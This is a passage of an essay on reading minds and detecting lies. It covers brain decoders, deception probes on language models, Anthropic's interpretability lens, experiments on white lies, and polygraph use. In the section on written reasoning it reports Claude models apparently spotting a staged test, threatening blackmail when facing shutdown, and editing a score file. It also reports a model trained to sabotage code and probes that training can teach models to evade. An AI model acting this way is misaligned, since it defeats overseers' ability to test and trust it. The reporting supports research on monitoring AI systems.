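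Even a scan that read a single promise with 71% accuracy would be of little use to the payroll client. If 5% of contractors were cheats, almost nine in ten of the people it flagged would be honest. Haynes cautioned in Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions* that the research could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers first have to observe people thinking the different kinds of thoughts.

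A decoder trained in one situation may also fail in another. Uithol, Görgen, Haynes and colleagues (2023) tested this with 26 people in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*. Participants saw a picture of a breakfast or a supermarket and a sentence describing their situation, for example that they had poured some milk and put the lid back on. They decided whether to open the carton or put it down, then waited six seconds before answering. When the decoder was trained and tested on the same setting and the same reason for acting, it was right 54% to 56% of the time, depending on the brain region, and it still beat the 50% chance level when the reason changed. When it was trained on one setting and tested on the other, it was right 50% to 52% of the time, not reliably better than guessing.

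A contractor's intention to deliver might similarly look different in a quiet week and in a crisis. The evidence for this is weak, though, because accuracy was so low to begin with that the researchers could easily have missed a faint signal common to both settings.

Both experiments studied intentions that were easy to keep. In Bratman's account, intentions resist reconsideration, but these volunteers had no incentive to subtract instead of add. The scans therefore don't show whether a firm intention looks different from a passing choice.

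### Words in the brain

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used MRI to scan the brains of three people as they listened to 16 hours of stories, and built a decoder for each person. The US National Institutes of Health describes the results in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). On new stories, the decoders got some words right but more often produced the gist, and they did much better than chance on several measures. When one person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The researchers could also tell which of five short stories a participant was silently telling themselves.

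The decoder needed the subject's cooperation. A decoder trained on one person did not work on another, so each subject had to agree to hours of training. Participants could also defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. An emulated brain would have less protection, because whoever held the file could play 16 hours of stories to a copy without its consent, though the copy could still refuse to pay attention.

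*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with four people who could not speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease or a stroke. Surgeons had placed small arrays of electrodes in their motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Participants imagined saying one of seven short words, and a program tried to identify it. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The program identified one woman's imagined words 72.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% for words she tried to say aloud.

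The system could also decode sentences as participants imagined them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong in three participants. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got between 26% and 54% wrong in two participants.

These participants were imagining speech on purpose, but the researchers also found traces of inner speech they had not asked for. One woman memorized a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The electrodes picked up the direction of each arrow while she waited, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They picked up nothing when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorized a drawn line, which she could do without words. When two other participants silently counted shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. When the researchers asked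 participants to think freely about such things as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly gibberish.

Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech picked up some imagined speech, so a speech implant might broadcast private thoughts by accident. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first trains the decoder to treat imagined speech as silence, which worked on recordings but had not yet been tried in live use. The second keeps the decoder locked until the user imagines a password. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had imagined the password 98.75% of the time. The password helps prevent accidental disclosure, but whoever runs the decoder could remove the lock.

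*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) follows one of the four participants, who used a speech decoder on his own almost every day from the 281st day after his operation. The decoder had a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, and its software kept recalibrating itself as his brain signals drifted. He could switch on a privacy mode that stopped the software from recording. The main advance is that the decoder worked reliably for months, outside short laboratory sessions.

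Decoders that need no surgery recover less information from the brain than implanted ones. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used data from 723 people who read or listened to text while sensors on or near their heads recorded electrical or magnetic signals. The method could identify words missing from its training data, and it improved steadily as the researchers added data. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) turned brain activity into written descriptions of videos that people were watching or remembering.

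All of these decoders recover words, or the content of what someone sees, hears or remembers. A person who imagines the sentence "I'll deliver in June" may intend to deliver, but could equally be rehearsing a lie or recalling a line from a contract. If the subject in Kavka's toxin puzzle muttered "I will drink that toxin" with no intention of drinking it, a word decoder would still recover the sentence perfectly.

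### Probes for deceptive answers

As a language model works on a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. To build one that detects deception, researchers collect activations from answers they have labelled honest or deceptive, and find the weighted sum of the numbers that best separates the two groups. They can then use that sum to score new answers. They don't need to know what any of the numbers mean, so a probe might work even on a brain emulation that someone had built cell by cell without understanding it, as long as they had enough labelled examples.

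Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In his main data set, the model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once told to be honest and once told to answer falsely. He measured the chance that a probe would rate a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The probes scored at least 0.998 on all four models. A classifier that saw only the text of the answers scored about 0.5, so the probes were using information that the words did not show.

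A score this high doesn't make a probe safe for screening. Suppose a probe scored 0.98 on real contractors, and its readings for cheats and honest contractors followed bell curves of equal width. With the cut-off halfway between the two averages, it would catch 93% of cheats and wrongly flag 7% of honest contractors. If 5% of contractors were cheats, about three in five of those flagged would be honest.

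Kumar's probes also did badly on kinds of deception they had not been trained on. He built a second data set in which the model played a character who deceives, and a third in which its answer contradicted what it seemed to believe. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-played deception | Tested on answers against belief |
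|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-played deception | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers against belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 is worse than 0.5 because the probe consistently rates honest answers as more deceptive. Someone who knew this could reverse the probe and score 0.85, but an inspector facing a new kind of lie would have no way to know that it needed reversing. Kumar checked whether he had read the wrong layer of the model, but switching to the best layer for the new data did not help. He also found that no single quantity inside the model separated honest answers from deceptive ones, which makes it less likely that inspectors could detect lying by monitoring one signal. A probe limited to the main direction in which the activations varied scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five such directions all scored above 0.9.

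Changes in writing style also made the probes less accurate. Kumar had the model answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot, and the largest model's probe fell to chance level. He then trained new probes on ordinary answers and four of the styles, and they averaged about 0.98 on the other four. An inspector could therefore remove some errors by training on more varied examples, but would have to think of the right variations.

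The labels were also doubtful. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes scored these answers as just as deceptive as the real lies, so they were apparently detecting that the model had been told to lie, whether or not it did. Kumar says this could be a sign of an intent to deceive, but a probe that merely recognized the instruction would give the same scores. The payroll client might therefore be unable to distinguish a contractor that considers cheating and decides against it from one that cheats.

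Developers might be tempted to train a model until a probe stops flagging it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

### Whether models describe themselves correctly

An inspector could ask a model what it is thinking, if its answers were reliable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, tests this on its Claude models. The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the tool finds the pattern of activations that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Comparing these patterns with the model's current activations gives a ranked list of words the model is primed to produce,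 including many it never does.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was near the top of the list just before the model answered "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with an equally strong one for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

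The researchers also split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it alone worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. So the model's reports draw on a small, identifiable part of its activity.

In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they planted "lightning", it reported lightning, and across 100 concepts it named the right one in most trials. But when they planted nothing and started the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". Although a forced answer is weak evidence of what a model would volunteer, this result suggests that an inspector who asks leading questions will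 get an answer whether or not there is anything to report.

Asking about a thought can also produce it. When the researchers told the model to ignore a topic while it copied out an unrelated sentence, the topic appeared on the lens less often than when they told the model to concentrate on it, but more often than when they never mentioned it. In some cases, just mentioning the topic worked almost as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. An inspector who asks whether a contractor is thinking of defaulting might therefore find "default" among its thoughts.

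A self-report can also be accurate about one part of the model and wrong about another. In Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable part of its activity. When asked to name the language, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so its Spanish writing did not depend on the part that answered the questions. The researchers caused this mismatch on purpose, and it might be rare in ordinary use, but it shows that a model can sincerely misdescribe what it is doing.

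Complicated plans may be easier to catch than habits. When the researchers deleted the readable part, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. A fraud that needed careful planning would probably have to pass through the part that inspectors can read, but a bad habit picked up in training might bypass it for the same reason that fluent Spanish did.

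Anthropic studied its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. The lens is known to miss concepts that a single token can't express.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An inspector who could rely on this text would hardly need a probe, because anyone can read it. But a model can also take steps that it doesn't write down. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered "8". The lens showed "spider" partway through, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer became 6. Claude could also work out 3² − 2 while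 copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

Unwritten steps can also affect whether a model behaves well. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an email assistant that learns an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lens before it wrote anything, which suggests that it had recognized the scenario as a test. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Anyone who judged the model only by its good behaviour would have missed one of the reasons for it. The payroll client's staged Junes would have the same problem if her contractor could tell they were staged.

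Other examples come closer to reading an intention. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. Anthropic's researchers also examined a model that their colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. When it began an ordinary programming task, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". It showed no such words for an unmodified model.

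Someone still has to interpret the words the lens produces. "Fake" apparently referred to the model's situation in the blackmail scenario and to the model's own work in the sabotage case. The researchers could tell which was meant because they had designed both situations. An inspector who found "fake" in a contractor's mind would not know whether the contractor was planning a fraud or suspecting one. The examples also don't show how often written reasoning leaves out something important, because researchers chose them as illustrations.

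What a model would say about itself is still connected to what it does. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, but not on the tasks themselves. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in the tasks. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared on the lens during the tasks, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

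The payroll client could test an AI contractor's written reasoning herself. She might give one copy the facts of a staged June scenario and another copy the same facts plus a rival's offer. If only the second copy decides to abandon the job, the offer probably made the difference. She can then check whether that copy's reasoning mentions the offer. If it cites only technical problems with the payroll system, it has left out what probably drove the decision.

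### Who decides what counts as a lie

Researchers have much better access to a model than to a brain. The woman who memorized the arrows had 256 electrodes, each picking up signals from the cells near its tip, in a brain with tens of billions of cells. With a model, researchers can read every activation, run the same input again and change one concept to see the effect. They can also plant a thought or a goal, so they know the right answer before they test their method. It would be unethical to train a person to be a saboteur for such a test.

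Even with better access to a brain or model, researchers still have to decide what to look for. Kumar points out that existing tests of deception probes, including his own, rely on instructions to deceive, and it is unclear whether the results carry over to a model that deceives for its own reasons. In laboratory studies of human lie detection, by polygraph or brain scan, researchers usually tell subjects to lie as well. In both cases the experimenter decides which answers count as lies, while the subject may see them as following instructions or playing a game.

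Haynes and colleagues avoided this problem because their labels came from what each person went on to do. The payroll client could do the same on a larger scale. She could save the files of many contractors just after they made their promises, run copies through staged Junes, and label each file by whether its copies delivered. A probe trained on these files would learn from conduct, and it could check a new contractor much faster than hundreds of simulated Junes could. But Kumar's probes often failed when the kind of deception changed, so she would have no reason to trust hers with a contractor that defaulted in a way she had never staged.

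## Experiments on white lies, tact and accusation

A working probe would catch a contractor that plans to vanish with the deposit, but also one that insincerely praises a client's muddled spreadsheet or falsely tells her it didn't mind her rude email. Psychologists and economists have studied such small lies for decades, so there is some evidence about how common they are and whom they help.

### A week of recorded lies

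DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, asked 77 students and 70 members of the local community to keep a diary of their social interactions and lies for a week. They were to record any deliberate attempt to mislead, however small, though they could leave out answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?" The students reported about two lies a day, or roughly one for every three interactions, and the community members about one a day, or one for every five.

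Self-serving lies made up 45% of the students' lies and 57% of the community members', while kind lies, told for someone else's benefit, made up about a quarter in each group. The self-serving lies more often protected the liar's feelings or image than brought money or convenience. The kind lies included telling a woman in chemotherapy that she looked well when she looked worse than she had a few weeks before. When people misreported their feelings, they nearly always pretended to like something more than they did. Between two women, kind lies were as common as self-serving ones, but in pairs that included a man, self-serving lies were much more common.

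Some people lie much more than others. Community members told an average of nearly seven lies over the week, but half of them told four or fewer, six told none, and the most prolific told 30. Serota and colleagues (2021) describe the same pattern in later research. In one sample, most students told zero to two lies a day, while 5.8% of the students told nearly a quarter of all the lies. Universal mind reading would therefore expose a few people far more than everyone else.

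The diarists did not take their lies very seriously, and said they would tell about three quarters of them again. They thought the truth would have made both people feel a little worse, especially the person they lied to. This is evidence that everyday lies are kind, but the researchers asked only the liars. The diarists rated conversations in which they lied as less pleasant and less intimate than the others, although people may be more likely to lie when a conversation is already awkward.

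### Paying people to tell white lies

Erat and Gneezy (2011), in *White Lies*, offered people money for lies that would help someone else. One player, the sender, learned that a die had come up 2 and sent another player, the receiver, a message saying which number it was. The receiver then picked a number. If she picked 2, both players got $20, and if she picked any other number, both got $30. Only the sender knew these payoffs. A sender who expected the receiver to believe him could earn them each $10 more by lying.

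Of the 102 senders, 65% lied. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people are reluctant to lie even when everybody gains. Some senders also lied in another version, where a lie cost them a little and helped the receiver a lot. Women were more likely than men to tell this kind of lie.

Vanberg (2017), in *Who never tells a lie?*, doubted that the truth-tellers objected to lying. He repeated the experiment with 106 senders in Heidelberg and asked them what they expected to happen. This time 32 senders (30%) told the truth, but 24 of them expected the receiver to pick a different number from the one they sent, in which case telling the truth would earn both players more. Depending on how he counted the unclear answers, only 6% to 16% of senders seemed to object to lying as such. In two new experiments, where senders could be fairly sure that receivers would believe them, he found no evidence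 of a pure aversion to lying.

Nineteen of those 24 people said they had told the truth to get the largest payment. They expected their true statements to mislead. An inspector who checked only whether a contractor's statements were true would miss this deception, so she would also need to know what the contractor expected her to believe.

Cartwright, Xue and Brown (2021), in *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?*, reviewed 13 studies of lies that benefit both the liar and someone else, and 10 of them reported some reluctance to tell them. In their own experiment, one person guessed the results of ten coin tosses while another tossed the coin and marked the guesses. In one version, both earned money for each correct guess. Honest marking would give an average of 5, but the markers reported averages of 5.8 in Britain and 6.1 in China. None of the 69 markers claimed all ten, so they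 apparently exaggerated much less than they could have.

In *Prosocial Lies* (2015), Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer tested how people treat those who lie to help them. In a trust game, one player can pass money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to give back. Participants passed more money to people who had told a kind lie than to people who had told a self-serving truth. But participants trusted the kind liars less in a different game, where they had to decide whether to rely on what the other player told them. The difference matters to the payroll client because a contractor that tells kind lies may be a pleasant colleague and still give her misleading progress reports.

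### Saving face

In *On Face-Work* (1955), the sociologist Erving Goffman described how people help each other keep "face", the good impression of themselves they present to others. If a man's stomach rumbles during a meeting, he and everyone else act as if nothing has happened. DePaulo and colleagues drew on Goffman's work in predicting that many everyday lies would serve to avoid tension and hurt feelings.

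The philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguishes what people know from what they acknowledge. In "Concealment and Exposure" (1998), he imagines two people meeting at a party after one has published a bad review of the other's book. Each knows that the other knows about the review, but they talk about house prices and travel. If either of them mentioned it, they would have to deal with it immediately. Nagel thinks that leaving such things unacknowledged lets people who dislike or disagree with each other get along in public. He does not consider this dishonest, because everybody understands the convention.

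People also lie to save face. *On lies and hard truths* compared lying to get an unfair outcome with telling the truth to get the same outcome. When the two players had social contact and the receiver could tell whether the outcome was unfair, senders preferred to lie. Mind reading would remove this option. Some senders might then behave more fairly, but others might avoid meeting the people they treat badly.

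Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) argues that liars overrate the good their lies do. They judge each lie from their own point of view, underestimate the chance of discovery, and ignore the gradual damage to trust. Her examples include inflated letters of recommendation. If most teachers exaggerate, a teacher who writes an honest letter harms a good student, and employers learn little from any of the letters.

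The diaries support part of Bok's argument. The diarists thought that people mostly believed their lies at the time, but about a week later the students knew that the other person had discovered 23% of their lies, and the community members knew this of 15% of theirs. The true figures could be higher, since people don't always admit that they have seen through a lie. Bok's objection applies less to Goffman's meeting or Nagel's party, where nobody is trying to make anyone believe something false.

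### Accusing people with a machine's help

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, gave people an imperfect way to check for lies. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about what they intended to do the next weekend. After discarding poor answers, they trained a language model on the remaining statements and tested it on ones it had not seen.

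The model classified 67% of the statements correctly. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies. If lies had been less common, a larger share of the flagged statements would have been true.

Another 2,040 people, the judges, each read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. A judge earned 50p for a correct answer. If the judge accused the writer of lying, the writer missed out on a £2 bonus, even if the statement was true. The researchers divided the judges into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, one saw its verdict automatically, and one could buy the verdict for 5p. The last group could also choose to buy it, but the researchers withheld the verdict and refunded the money.

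Judges without the algorithm were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing, and accused only 19% of the writers. This restraint makes sense because a judge who can't tell lies from truth expects to earn 25p whichever answer she gives, but an accusation costs a stranger £2. Outside the laboratory, a false accusation can also damage the accuser's reputation. Von Schenk and colleagues add that people may assume others are telling the truth unless something looks wrong.

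When the verdict was for sale, 31% of judges bought it. Buyers accused 58% of the writers, compared with 20% for judges who did not buy. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85% of buyers made an accusation, compared with 40% of judges who saw the verdict automatically. Buyers don't seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with. In the group that never received the verdict, those who had asked for it accused 28% of writers and the others accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

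The published percentages also show how many accusations were right. The last row gives the result if 510 judges had always followed the algorithm.

| Group | Accusations | Writer had lied | Writer had told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict offered but withheld | 118 | 55 | 63 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict for sale | 162 | 83 | 79 |
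| Always following the algorithm | 326 | 206 | 120 |

Showing everyone the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the number of liars that judges caught, while the number of honest writers they accused barely changed. Judges made more accusations when the algorithm said "lie", but this was partly offset by fewer accusations when it said a statement was true. When the verdict was sold instead, judges caught fewer liars and accused more honest writers, though some of the difference between these two groups may be due to chance.

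von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the algorithm lets an accuser shift responsibility to the machine. They have only indirect evidence for this. Judges who said they would feel guilty about a wrong accusation were neither more nor less likely to buy the verdict, while those who thought the algorithm was better than they were at spotting lies were more likely to. People who pay for advice may also be the ones who already mean to follow it. But even if shifting blame was not their motive, a judge who accused on the algorithm's advice could afterwards say that she was only following it.

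The judges never met the writers and would not deal with them afterward. Someone who accuses a friend or colleague has to face the consequences, and may ignore the algorithm more often. An employer or official who uses such an algorithm on strangers is in much the same position as the judges.

### Whether mind readers would need tact

A white lie works only if the other person believes it. In Hanson's teams of brain emulations that read each other's surface thoughts, colleagues would know immediately that someone who called a dull presentation "great" was lying. People would presumably stop telling such lies, which might not be much of a loss. In the diaries, self-serving lies outnumbered kind ones by roughly two to one. Levine and Schweitzer's participants seem to have rewarded the goodwill behind a kind lie, and a mind reader could see that goodwill directly, along with the criticism.

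But Nagel's party suggests that tact doesn't depend on keeping secrets. The reviewer and the writer already know everything relevant, but they avoid discussing it because a spoken remark, unlike shared knowledge, calls for a reply. Two emulations that can see each other's irritation could also finish a meeting without mentioning it. Each would see that the other had noticed, and so on without end, so nothing would be even partly hidden. But the guests at the party are already in that position, and they still manage to talk about house prices.

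Mind reading would still make the party harder. Now the writer can hope that the reviewer isn't thinking about the review, but if he could read her mind, he might find that she was thinking of little else. Tact might then become mainly the mind reader's job. He could choose not to look, or look and say nothing, as the colleagues in Goffman's example do when they ignore a rumbling stomach.

This would not protect every white lie. If the woman in chemotherapy reads her visitor's mind, she will learn that she looks worse. She can decline, but if she does so because she fears what she will find, she has already guessed the answer. The visitor could try to think about something else, but that is hard to do on purpose, as Anthropic found with its models.

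Mutual mind readers would also have good reason not to accuse each other of everything they see. Friends who raised every insincere compliment they noticed would quarrel constantly, and both would be equally guilty. The payroll client has less reason to hold back if she can read the contractor but it can't read her. She could complain about every unflattering thought it has about her spreadsheet, while her own thoughts about its work stay hidden from it.

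## The record of lie detectors in institutions

For about a century, employers and governments have had something like the payroll client's one-sided view of the contractor, though their lie detectors are inaccurate. The way they have used these devices is our closest record of what institutions would do with a test of the mind.

### How a polygraph examiner reaches a verdict

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, pulse and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweat. No bodily reaction occurs only when people lie, so the examiner must compare a person's reactions with each other. The most common way to do this is the comparison-question method, also called the control-question method. India's chief justice, Balakrishnan, described it in the 2010 ruling *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*.

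Suppose a laptop goes missing from an office. The examiner first talks an employee through the test, because surprise can look like deceit on the chart. He then asks the relevant question, "Did you take the laptop?", and mixes in unrelated control questions, such as "Have you ever lied to get out of trouble?" He expects nearly everyone to lie and say no, a little uneasily. In theory, a thief reacts more strongly to the laptop question and an innocent employee to the control question. The examiner gives each reaction a positive or negative number, adds them up and compares the total with a standard value to judge the employee truthful, deceptive or uncertain.

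But an honest employee may react more strongly to the laptop question because he could lose his job over it. A thief can cheat by making himself react to the control questions, for example by biting his tongue. Balakrishnan calls such countermeasures the biggest concern about the test, since an examiner may not notice them.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, asked for a scientific review of polygraph screening. The National Research Council published it as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee of scientists estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about staged crimes. In the laboratory data, the median accuracy index was 0.86, on the same scale as the scores of Kumar's probes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

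The committee concluded that tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not learned to beat them. It thought accuracy in practice was almost certainly lower than the studies suggested, because volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose and field studies rarely have an independent record of who lied.

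Screening employees is even harder, because there is no specific incident to ask about. A broad question like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not have a clear answer. An employee who once mentioned a project's name to his wife, for example, might not know whether "no" is a lie.

The committee then considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence justified. Examiners can choose how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails, but a threshold that catches more spies also fails more loyal employees.

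At a sensitive setting, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies. It also fails 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 1,598 people. Of the 1,606 employees who fail, 8 are spies, so an employee who fails has about a 0.5% chance of being a spy, up from 0.1% before the test. But investigators would have to look into about 200 loyal people for every spy they found, and two spies would have passed.

At a strict setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The test now classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, though an agency that tested nobody and trusted everybody would be right about 99.9% of them. The table also includes two hypothetical tests that are much better than a polygraph.

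| Test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 2 | 39 | 5% |
| Test that is right about 99% of spies and 99% of loyal employees | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Test that catches 99% of spies and fails 1 loyal employee in 10,000 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 91% |

The sensitive polygraph would be quite useful to a detective who knew that one of two suspects was guilty, because a suspect who failed would have an 83% chance of being the culprit.

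The committee said that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees, and that agencies that used it at all should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests too, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive, and no such follow-up test exists for spies.

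### Why agencies kept using it

The Energy Department kept using polygraphs but cut the number of employees its screening programme covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

An inaccurate test can still be useful if people believe in it. The committee thought polygraph screening probably deters some spies and gets some people to admit what they have done because they believe in the machine, not because it is accurate. In the Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a former CIA officer with 27 years' service describes how examiners get these admissions. An examiner tells an applicant that the chart shows an anomaly, and the applicant volunteers a minor security breach, an undeclared relationship or some drug use from decades ago. Such admissions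 may not disqualify anyone, but they change how the agency sees the applicant.

Some people who react to the questions have nothing to admit. The same writer says that agencies have halted security clearances after strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even without any documented disqualifying behaviour. Those applicants have little hope of proving the test wrong, because it is hard to prove that something never happened.

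Examiners rarely learn of their mistakes, because people usually turn to a polygraph when they have little other evidence against which to check the result. The Center for Inquiry (2005) recounts that an examiner told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had never been shown to have made a mistake. Such a record is weak evidence of accuracy when results are so hard to check. An agency that wants people to believe in the polygraph also has a reason not to look closely for errors or publish them.

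Officials may also come to believe in the polygraph, and the committee warned that overconfidence in it could lead them to relax other security measures. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

### Who may test whom

American courts have mostly refused to admit polygraph results. A few states, including Georgia, Arizona and California, allow them under limited conditions, usually when both sides and the judge agree. Courts may be stricter than agencies partly because one side in a case always has an interest in attacking the test, while a job applicant at an intelligence agency has nobody to cross-examine the examiner.

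Private employers used polygraphs too, and Balakrishnan thought the US government's own screening had encouraged them. Congress stopped most of this private testing with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. Private employers generally may not require or request a lie detector test, or punish anyone for refusing one, according to the Department of Labor's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* notice.

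The exceptions are in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024). Private employers may use a polygraph in these cases:

- An employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion, which it must explain in writing beforehand.
- Security firms may test applicants who would guard such things as power plants, water supplies, cash or valuables.
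- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them, and employees with access when drugs go missing.

The theft exception makes statistical sense because requiring both access and suspicion narrows the test to a small group that probably includes the thief, which raises the base rate. But the Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, and it also lets the federal government test the staff of its intelligence agencies, applicants to them and many contractors. Spies are presumably much rarer than employees who steal, so Congress left the test in use where failing it is the weakest evidence of guilt. Accuracy can hardly have been the reason. Congress may have thought that a missed spy harms the country much more than a missed thief harms a shop, which is true, but a polygraph strict enough to flag few innocent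 people misses most spies.

### Brain scans in court

A brain scanner might detect lies better than a polygraph, since it measures activity in the brain, where lying happens, rather than sweat. In the 2000s a company called Cephos sold lie detection by functional MRI, and one of its customers, Lorne Semrau, tried to use the result in his criminal trial. *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), the judgment that settled his appeal, describes the test in detail.

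Semrau ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors said he had billed the government under a code that paid more than the treatment justified, and he said he had acted in good faith. In December 2009 the head of Cephos, Steven Laken, scanned him twice while he answered questions such as whether he had used the code to cheat Medicare, the public health insurer. A display showed him instructions to lie on some questions and tell the truth on others, so that Laken could compare his brain activity. The result was "not deceptive" for the first scan, on the billing code, but deceptive for the second, on charges for a different test. Semrau said he had been very tired, so in January Laken repeated the second scan in the evening with shorter questions, and the result was "not deceptive".

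Laken testified that his laboratory studies had found accuracy between 86% and 97%, but admitted that one with a more realistic mock crime had found only 71%. He also described a "huge false positive problem". In one study, the method correctly identified truth-tellers only 6% of the time. If that rate had applied to Semrau's scans, an honest man would have had only about a 1% chance of passing two out of three, so it can't have been a good guide to his results. A statistician testified that no usable error rates existed.

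The trial court excluded the evidence, and the jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud. The appeal court, the first in the country to consider the question, agreed with the exclusion in 2012. It gave several reasons:

- Nobody had tested the method on people facing prison, or on lies about conduct years earlier. Semrau was 63, and the volunteers in the studies were between 18 and 50.
- Repeating the test after a bad result could justify testing anyone until they passed. A dishonest contractor could do the same with a program that examines its file.
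- Semrau's lawyer had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so a failure would have cost his client nothing.
- The result covered all the answers together. Laken conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions.

Judge Stranch also doubted whether anyone could ever measure the error rate in real cases, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) described the decision as right, at least given what scientists knew then.

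In 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted Aditi Sharma, a student, of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic, relying partly on a brain-signature test. Sharma sat silently with electrodes on her scalp while someone read out statements such as "I bought arsenic". Software looked for electrical patterns that, according to the test's inventor, appear when people remember doing something but not when they have only heard about it. Sharma maintained that she was innocent, and a higher court later released her on bail.

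Two years later, in *Selvi*, India's Supreme Court banned compulsory polygraphs, brain tests and "truth serum" interviews. It relied mainly on the right against self-incrimination, but also considered how investigators had used the tests. The police had claimed that they needed the tests for the gravest crimes, and that the tests would replace beatings. The court found that investigators had used the tests to speed up their work, whatever the offence, and thought they would come to rely on them instead of investigating thoroughly. An official manual called it "important" to make victims of alleged sexual offences available for testing, and television stations had broadcast videos of drugged suspects.

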